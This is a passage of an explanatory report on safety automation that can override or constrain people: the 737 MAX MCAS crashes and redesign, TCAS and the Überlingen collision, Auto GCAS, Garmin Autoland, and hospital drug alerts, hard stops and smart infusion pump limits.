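The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, the missing guidance, the miscalibration and the incomplete defect report. The ninth is that the crew did not manage the alerts, the repeated trim and the radio calls effectively. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses in flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in the pilots' training. Molloy (2019) summarises the findings in *Lion Air Flight 610*, writing that Boeing was the catalyst but the disaster would not have happened without the other factors.

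Boeing put more emphasis on the crews' actions. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that, in Boeing's view, the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The NTSB took no position on this in its 2019 recommendations because, as it said when it published them, they did not include an analysis of the pilots' actions.

Investigators disagreed more openly about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the accident to MCAS and included little about the crew's performance. It also attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production.

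The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the nose-down movements, but published comments disputing much of the rest of the report. It thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust, as well as the airline's failure to prepare its pilots for the procedure in the FAA's order. France's BEA also thought the report had neglected the crew's actions.

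The American and French criticism is persuasive as an account of the flight, since more nose-up trim before the cutout, or less thrust, would probably have kept the aircraft controllable. Even so, Boeing should not have rated the failure as only major, because that rating relied on pilots doing better than this crew did. The crew had received an order written for this failure and used the right switches, but they lost control because they left out a step that appeared only in a note.

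### The redesign

The FAA identified seven problems that Boeing had to solve before the MAX could fly again.

| What had failed | What changed |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time |
| Each correction by the pilot reset MCAS | MCAS can activate once per high-angle event, and the pilot's trim only pauses it |
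| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the alerts together | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and pilots need new ground and simulator training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX |
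| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser and required a quick response | Each flight-control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |
| A miscalibrated sensor passed through repair and on to an aircraft | Repairers make a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors before each aircraft returned to service |

The first three changes matter most. The two angle-of-attack readings differed by about 20° on the Lion Air aircraft and 59° on the Ethiopian one, so comparing them would have disabled MCAS on both. With only two sensors, the computers cannot determine which one is wrong, but they can disable MCAS whenever the two disagree. MCAS gives the column the feel that the rules require, and FAA tests found that the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. Airbus's angle-of-attack protection compares three sensors, but it still failed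 on Qantas 72.

MCAS also now activates only if the measured angle rises past the threshold after the flaps are up, so a sensor already stuck high when the flaps retract no longer triggers it.

Some of the original design remains. Pulling the column still does not stop MCAS, because MCAS has to work while the pilot pulls. If the computers detect an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps operating using the other. The FAA accepted this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one command of up to 2.5°. Comparing the two sensors cannot reveal an error smaller than 5.5°, and Boeing and the FAA included such errors in their simulator tests.

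Those tests used four airline crews, each of which faced at least four of seven failure scenarios, this time with the alerts. Four crews are too few to reveal an uncommon mistake. If one crew in ten would mishandle a failure, there is a 66% chance that all four would handle it correctly. The more important result is therefore the FAA's conclusion that no failure of the redesigned trim system requires the pilots to respond immediately.

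### The stall warning that would not stop

Even after the redesign, a bad sensor can still set off a false stall warning from the stick shaker for a whole flight, as it did before the redesign for the Lion Air crew that landed safely. Several foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence the shaker by pulling a circuit breaker.

In 42 simulator tests, FAA pilots tried to silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. They could not reach the breaker with their belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat and took a long time to find it. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker also silenced the shaker but created new hazards that were hard to spot. The FAA decided against the procedure, though Canada and the European Union allowed it.

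The FAA rated a false stick shaker as major, which meant that crews did not need a way to turn it off. Boeing had given unwanted MCAS activation the same rating before the crashes. The evidence for the stick shaker rating was better, including tests with airline crews and years of similar failures on the 737 NG. But an independent panel advising the FAA agreed that reducing false alerts was desirable, and under the FAA's own guidance, crews should have a way to suppress a false alert that interferes with safe flying. The tests showed that pulling the circuit breakers was a bad way to silence the shaker, but a purpose-built switch within the pilots' reach would avoid those problems.

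### The rules in force in late 2026

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff took that as evidence that the regulations themselves were flawed.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, which focused on assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could cause, and to require the same of manufacturers of other airliners. It also asked for better ways to test whether pilots recognise and respond to failures as designers expect, and for the certification rules to require them. The FAA applied the first recommendation in its review of the MAX, but in 2020 it was still planning how to assess other airliners.

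Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The manuals must describe the system and explain what to do when it malfunctions. These requirements address the omission of MCAS, but they do not ensure that a busy crew will recognise a failure.

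The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, mainly requires manufacturers to limit the risk that two failures, one of which could have gone undetected for more than one flight, will combine to cause a catastrophe. It also makes safety assessments more consistent across an aircraft's systems. The rule lists the NTSB recommendations it addresses, and those of 2019 are not among them. The list includes a 2014 recommendation for guidance and training to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology. That guidance could expose a weak assumption about pilots, but in 2019 the NTSB had asked for methods of testing such assumptions.

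The standard for crew alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, was already in force when the MAX was certified. It requires alerts that help the crew identify a problem and decide what to do, and that stay easy to notice and understand when several occur at once. The FAA had excused the MAX from parts of the standard because its alerting system came from older 737s. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types after 27 December 2022 unless their alerting systems distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped crews decide what to deal with first.

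The two remaining versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, missed that deadline, and Congress waived the requirement for them. Supporters of the waiver argued that pilots who move between versions of the 737 should find the same alerts in each, and that the existing system had a long safety record on the 737 NG. But the NG did not have MCAS, so its record is weak evidence of how well crews could have handled the alerts in the two accidents.

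In return for the waiver, Congress required that the MAX get an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Shepardson and Catchpole report in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that the MAX 10's enhanced alerting system will include the shut-off.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October, which completed approval of the MAX family, according to *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (Haynes, 2026). Under the waiver law, airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to fit both additions to MAX aircraft already in service. Until October 2029, some crews may therefore still have no purpose-built switch to silence a false stall warning.

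## Collision avoidance and emergency landing: systems that give orders or take over

MCAS moved the controls of the 737 MAX without the pilots' knowledge. Three other systems also take authority that usually belongs to the pilot, but pilots know about them and have largely accepted them. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) orders crews to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Garmin's Autoland lands a light aircraft or small jet when the pilot is unable to. Each of these systems acts only in one kind of emergency, whereas flight-envelope protection limits the pilot's inputs throughout a flight.

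### How TCAS works

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Its computer sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies contain each aircraft's altitude, and the delay before a reply arrives gives its distance. The computer then estimates how long it will be before the two aircraft are at their closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Time is a better trigger than distance because closing speeds vary widely. Two airliners meeting head-on can close a gap of ten nautical miles in about 40 seconds, but one slowly overtaking another may take many minutes to close the same gap. If two aircraft converge very slowly, the calculated time can remain long even when they are dangerously near, so TCAS also reacts when they come within a minimum distance of each other.

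The first alert is a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic". Its threshold is 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, according to an FAA briefing for ICAO. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 15 to 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also close in height, TCAS issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", which is an order despite its name. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. Pilots have five seconds to respond, and a climb or descent order normally requires a rate of 1,500 feet a minute.

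### Überlingen: two crews, two authorities

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was crossing its path at the same height, 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute from the recorders.

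| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | Level |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS orders a faster descent |
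| 13 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

When TCAS issued its first orders, the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a little over 35 seconds, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the orders.

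The controller's instruction reached the Tupolev crew first. The instructor in command told the pilot flying to descend while the controller was still speaking. A co-pilot with no duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was actually to their left.

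The crews could have avoided the collision if both had followed the same authority. Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been wider.

The rules at the time did not settle which authority came first. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also told crews to contact the other aircraft before following one. The Boeing training manual described flying against an order only as "not recommended". The BFU called the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed them among the systemic causes, along with the Swiss air traffic service's long-standing tolerance of having one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. The Boeing pilots had practised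 TCAS orders in a simulator, while the Tupolev crew had done their practical TCAS training in an aircraft on the ground.

ICAO now requires pilots to follow TCAS orders even if a controller instructs them otherwise. According to OPSGROUP's summary, the exception is when a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, would make following the order unsafe. Putting TCAS first makes sense because a controller's radar picture can be several seconds old, and the controller usually learns of a TCAS order only when a pilot reports it. The two aircraft's computers have also coordinated their orders, so a crew that ignores its order may fly into the path of the other aircraft as that crew follows its own.

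Pilots do not always apply the rule under pressure. In June 2011 a Germanwings A319 and a small business jet passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally over Switzerland, after a controller put them on converging paths. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on PPRuNe.

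Engineers also changed the TCAS software. At Überlingen, TCAS kept ordering the Tupolev to climb until the collision, although both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate. TCAS can reverse its orders when the first ones aren't working, but EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, found weaknesses in how it did so. According to an FAA booklet, the next version, 7.1, improves reversals when one aircraft is following another up or down, which gives TCAS a way to adapt when one crew disobeys.

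### How often pilots obey

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. They found 1,256 initial TCAS orders in more than nine million flight hours, about one every 7,000 hours. They checked whether each aircraft was climbing or descending as ordered eight seconds after the order, using both a strict method and one that allowed for the pilot's reaction time and a normal rate of acceleration.

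| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict figures, which have attracted the most attention, probably understate how well pilots follow the orders. About two-thirds of the orders were to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that height. A pilot who is slowing the climb but has not levelled off after eight seconds counts as flying in the opposite direction. Many of these crews had intended to level off anyway, which may be why some responded slowly.

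The results for orders to climb or descend are more worrying. By either method, pilots followed at most about a third of them correctly. In the closest encounters, aircraft tended to pass further apart when pilots obeyed, but only five of those encounters involved a correctly followed climb or descent. The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Lack of practice may contribute, since the *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered the rarer orders, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

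Some errors came from the wording of the instructions. Pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" were supposed to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which they increased it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

Crews can also leave TCAS in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no orders. Michalski and Drozdowski found this on 0.6% of airline flights in a two-week sample, and suspected that most cases were mistakes. The display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so a crew may not notice that TCAS will not give orders.

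Airbus responded to poor compliance by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. 50SkyShades reports that the company fitted this feature to the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. With the autopilot on, the aircraft flies the ordered climb or descent, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director shows how to follow the order. Airbus also describes a companion function that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace by making the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more slowly when traffic is nearby.

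Coupling TCAS to the autopilot removes the delay while a pilot reacts, but experimental evidence for automatic manoeuvres is mixed. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs. Automatic manoeuvres raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This may be because pilots are more inclined to intervene when the autopilot seems to be steering towards the danger.

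### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS uses a digital map of the terrain to repeatedly calculate the path the fighter would take if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system always flies the manoeuvre itself and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Its designers ranked three requirements:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or put it out of control.
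2. **Do not impede the pilot.** The system must stay out of the way during normal flying, including aggressive manoeuvres near the ground.
3. **Avoid the ground.** The system prevents a collision if it can do so without breaking the first two requirements.

The system's purpose comes last in its order of priorities. According to the FAA VAIL project, the computer does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that its manoeuvre would help. Pilots would switch off a system that kept pulling them away from the ground unnecessarily, and so lose its protection. An unexpected pull-up could also distract or disorient them.

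An automatic recovery system can intervene later than a system that only warns the pilot. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30° and 450 knots. A 5 g pull-up would use roughly 600 feet of height. If the pilot took two seconds to react to a warning, the aircraft would lose another 760 feet before it began to recover. The warning would therefore have to sound at more than twice the height, where a pilot on a low-level exercise might still be planning to pull out safely. An automatic system can wait until almost any pilot who was aware of the ground would already have acted.

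Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, use the term "nuisance budget" for the limited number of unneeded activations that pilots will tolerate. Pilots can override any recovery, including a mistaken one, with a paddle switch on the control stick.

Auto GCAS is designed to stop pilots from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Pilots who do not realise they are about to crash have no reason to eject. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the US Air Force introduced the system on F-16s in 2014, and in an undated article credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Space Daily describes the fourth confirmed case, in which the system saved a pilot who had lost consciousness during training. This case is particularly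 convincing evidence because an unconscious pilot could not have responded to a warning.

A list of saves does not give a failure rate. It omits unneeded pull-ups and any crash in which the system acted too late or, by design, did nothing because the data were uncertain. The FAA VAIL project makes a stronger claim, that the F-16 has had no accident of this kind since Auto GCAS was introduced. To test that claim, investigators would need to know which aircraft had the system and whether it was switched on in each F-16 accident.

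Airliners might benefit too. According to an entry on future aviation technology from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, engineers see no reason why similar technology could not work in them, but pilots insist on keeping the final authority. Airliners also cannot pull up as hard as fighters, so the system would have to act earlier, when it is harder to tell a dangerous approach to the ground from a normal one.

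### Autoland and its first emergency

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding. Unlike an ordinary autopilot, it needs no instructions from the pilot once it is active. It chooses an airport, taking into account distance and runway length, and reports its actions to air traffic control. It then flies there, lands, stops, and gives the passengers instructions for getting out.

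Automatic emergency landing is rarely needed, but the need is real. In 2024 a passenger landed a King Air, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, after its pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest (AIN, *NTSB*, 2026). Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, has spread to more than 15 models (Walsh, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026). The latest include the single-engined Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, 2026). Only one emergency activation has been recorded (Daleo, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026).

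Garmin Autoland first activated in service on 20 December 2025, aboard a King Air B200 that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin had lost pressure. At high altitude this can quickly make people confused or unconscious, so Autoland treats it as a sign that the crew may be unable to fly. Buffalo River Aviation, the operator, told FLYING Magazine's sources that the system activated by itself after the cabin pressure fell to an unsafe level. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) confirms that neither pilot was incapacitated.

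The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Autoland landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The operator said in a statement, quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, that the pilots were ready to resume manual control if anything went wrong.

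This was management by exception, and the pilots' decision not to object was defensible. Lack of oxygen can impair judgement before a person notices it, and the crew could watch the system and stop it if necessary. But they were trusting a system that had never landed an aircraft in a real emergency. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test.

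During the landing, Autoland's automatic radio message also reported that the crew was incapacitated, which the operator later had to correct, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, as quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). Controllers were therefore wrong about who could fly the plane. The error did no harm here, but a pilot who took back control without being able to tell them could have surprised them. A message that Autoland was active and the crew's condition unknown would have been more accurate.

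### When a transfer of authority is justified

TCAS, Auto GCAS and Autoland each have a narrow task whose goal the pilot almost certainly shares, such as avoiding a mountain or another aircraft. Designers still have to decide how to avoid a collision, but the limited choice of manoeuvres makes that easier to test. TCAS chooses how fast to climb or descend, and Auto GCAS flies one basic recovery. Autoland has the broadest task, so its single success leaves more situations untested.

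These systems rarely trigger, so the pilot remains in charge for nearly all of every flight. At the European rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive a TCAS order about once a decade. Pilots therefore get little practice at following these orders, which makes the case for automatic execution stronger than TCAS's safety record alone would suggest.

Nuisance activations have to be rarer still. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly unneeded warnings when real danger is uncommon, as with hospital drug alerts. Auto GCAS reduces nuisance activations by waiting before it acts. TCAS cannot wait as long, because it must leave time for two crews to respond and their aircraft to move apart.

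The Überlingen collision shows why everyone also needs to know which instruction takes priority. The rule has to cover people outside the cockpit, because the controller's instruction was reasonable given what he knew, though it came too late. Controllers need to know when a crew is following TCAS, but at Überlingen the first report that a crew was doing so came 13 seconds before the collision.

Pilots should also be able to override these systems, but how easily should depend on who else relies on the system. A fighter pilot who overrides Auto GCAS mainly risks one aircraft, while a crew that ignores TCAS also endangers another aircraft whose pilots may already be obeying it. According to US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Pilots should therefore need a stronger reason to reject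 a TCAS order than to stop an Auto GCAS recovery.

The original MCAS shows that a narrow task and a supposedly rare trigger are not enough by themselves.

A serious objection even to well-designed systems is that each one adds another case for the crew to recognise. The Tupolev crew had to reconcile a TCAS order with a controller's instruction. The Colorado crew had to decide, with oxygen masks on, whether to let an unfamiliar system land their aircraft. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of systems. With TCAS, a terrain warning, a stall warning and a controller, there are six pairs of instructions that might conflict, and each pair needs a rule.

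The objection is strongest where safety depends on a conscious crew correctly interpreting a rare order within seconds, and weakest where the pilot is unconscious and does not have to recognise anything. Designers can reduce the burden on crews by deciding in advance which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, as the Tupolev's manual did by ranking terrain warnings above TCAS. Crews still need to practise such conflicts, because the Tupolev's crew flew against TCAS even though their manual prohibited it.

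## Hospital drug alerts and dose limits: which warnings clinicians can override

An airline pilot may receive a TCAS order about once a decade, but hospital computers warn clinicians about drugs every day. Clinicians override most of these warnings, and many of the overrides are correct because the typical warning concerns an order that is safe for that patient. A hospital can instead block the order. In a randomised trial, blocking orders changed prescribing far more than the usual safeguard did, but the ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients had waited for drugs they needed.

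### How pumps and prescribing systems check a dose

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. On an older pump, the nurse enters only this rate, in millilitres per hour, so the pump cannot distinguish a normal dose from a fatal one. A smart pump has a drug library, a list of the hospital's drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose, which the pump compares with the limits.

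As in aircraft, the limits can be soft or hard. If the dose passes a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If it passes a hard limit, the pump will not run until the nurse enters a different dose or stops using the drug library. Some pumps also warn when a nurse changes the rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

Electronic prescribing systems check earlier, when a doctor orders the drug, by comparing the order with the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies, age and kidney function. If the software finds a problem, it usually displays a message. A soft stop lets the doctor continue, sometimes after giving a reason, and a hard stop blocks the order.

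The two safeguards catch different mistakes. A pump can catch a misplaced decimal point, but it cannot detect a wrong patient or a dose that differs from the doctor's order unless the hospital has linked it to the prescribing system. The prescribing system has the patient's records but cannot control what a nurse later types into the pump.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a checker flags 95% of dangerous orders and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 orders it would produce these results:

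| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, about 2%, concern a dangerous order. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time but would let through all 95 dangerous orders the checker had caught.

A more sensitive checker would barely change this, because even if it caught all 100 dangerous orders, only 2% of its alerts would be true. Cutting false alarms from 5% of safe orders to 1% would raise that figure to about 9%. Checking only the kinds of orders that are often dangerous helps most. If 1 in 20 of the checked orders were dangerous, half of the original checker's alerts would be true.

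Real orders are not always clearly safe or clearly dangerous. A warning that two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding is correct but calls for no action if the doctor has already arranged extra blood tests. Clinicians who see too many of these nuisance alerts start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the warnings that could prevent harm.

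### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

In the most recent pooled estimate, clinicians overrode about 80% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55% to 96%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to more than 90%. These figures come from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

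An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), covered more types of alert. In these studies, pharmacists or doctors usually checked the patient's records afterwards to judge whether the override was justified. Depending on the study, they judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides justified, but 0% to 95% of interaction alert overrides. The 0% comes from an intensive care study that assessed only 15 such overrides, all from cases where the clinician had called the warning inaccurate.

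A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that clinicians are careless. Their stated reasons do not show whether they were careless either. One of the most common, "will monitor", may be a sound plan or just the quickest way to close the window, and the prescribing record may not show whether anyone monitored the patient.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review by Bell, Khimji and colleagues, found that prescribing improved in 58 of 69 studies of many kinds of alert. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but only eight of the 13 randomised trials, which suggests that the studies with weaker designs overestimated the alerts' benefit.

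*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers only interaction alerts, using seven randomised trials and one other study with a total of 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they targeted were 14% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty ranged from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts may prevent some harm but the trials have not shown that they do.

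### The hard-stop trial in Philadelphia

If clinicians ignore warnings, a hospital could block their orders instead. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in a trial published in 2010. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, so it was a strong candidate for a block.

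The trial ran at two hospitals from August 2006, and HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the design. The 1,981 clinicians were almost all resident doctors, and the rest were nurse practitioners. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the new alert. When a clinician in this group ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, a pop-up message appeared saying that the system could not process the order.

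Strom called it a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could override it in two ways. They could state that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or, if they had any other reason, they had to phone the pharmacist. For the control group, the hospitals kept their existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

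The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |
| Patients with delayed treatment identified | 4 | None reported |

The effect on prescribing was large, but two patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm. The ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after about six of its planned seven months. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be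 unethical. It allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored it for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

The measure of success hid this problem because it counted a response as desirable whether the doctor switched to a safer antibiotic or gave up on a drug the patient needed. The ten-minute limit may also have understated the effect of usual practice, because a pharmacist's call could come later. The trial counted orders rather than bleeds, so it cannot show whether the block prevented more harm than it risked. There was about one delay for every 50 alerts, which is a serious drawback if most of the blocked orders would have done no damage.

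The board's decision was reasonable because about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, some for legitimate reasons.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a milder measure in a companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. They compared an ordinary alert about warfarin and a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen with one that the clinician had to answer before continuing. Requiring an answer had no detectable benefit. Together the trials suggest that the block changed behaviour because it was hard to get past, and that an extra click is not enough. In a later review, hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but other studies reported delayed care and clinicians who avoided the blocked steps.

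### Pump limits and how nurses get round them

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library. Nurses overrode 93% of the soft-limit alerts and 98% of the alerts about large rate changes. Many of those changes were probably deliberate, since nurses often adjust doses step by step until the drug has the right effect.

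Souza and colleagues also report about one "good catch", an alert after which the nurse changed the programme, for every 35 infusions. Hard limits account for 68% of these catches, partly because nurses cannot override a hard limit, so every hard-limit alert counts as a catch. The data do not show how many of the original doses would have harmed patients.

Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, examined five units in Bogotá during 2023. The hard limit, which clinicians cannot override, was 15 mg an hour for the sedative midazolam, and someone tried to programme 200. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram a minute, and blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The pumps therefore blocked both a dose 350 times the limit, which can only have been a slip, and one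 just above it, which might have been a considered decision about a very sick patient.

*Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* reports a similar pattern. The pumps intercepted 92 programming errors, about 97% of them through hard limits. The researchers judged that almost half of the errors could have caused moderate to catastrophic harm.

A nurse who disagrees with a limit can usually switch the pump to basic mode, in which it runs at whatever rate the nurse enters, with no drug name and no dose limits. Nurses used basic mode for 4% of infusions in the Baxter data and 34% in Bogotá, where the units were in their first year with the monitoring software. Some of this use may be due to drugs missing from the library or nurses being unused to it. But a hard limit that is too tight can also lead a nurse to use basic mode, which removes the protection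 against decimal errors.

Alamer and Alanazi (2023), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, describe a hospital that dealt with both causes. Pharmacists and nurses in six intensive care units received immediate reports of any infusion programmed outside the library, and library use in those units reached 100%. Other departments still bypassed it 34% of the time. The hospital also changed the limits that staff considered too strict.

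### Deciding what to block, what to show and what to remove

Hard stops suit orders that no patient could legitimately need. Good examples are isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient, and midazolam at 200 mg an hour for anyone. No trial has compared a hospital that reserves hard stops for such orders with one that uses them widely. The argument for using them sparingly is based on the delays in Philadelphia and the use of basic mode on pumps.

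Most alerts concern orders that are sometimes right, so many systems sort the alerts by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that uses three tiers. In 2024 the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions.

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped |
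|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 97% |

The reminders were close to useless, so a hospital would lose little by removing them. The difference between the other tiers is harder to interpret, because each contained different kinds of error and doctors found some easier to accept than others. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency errors, which take seconds to correct, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not match the diagnosis.

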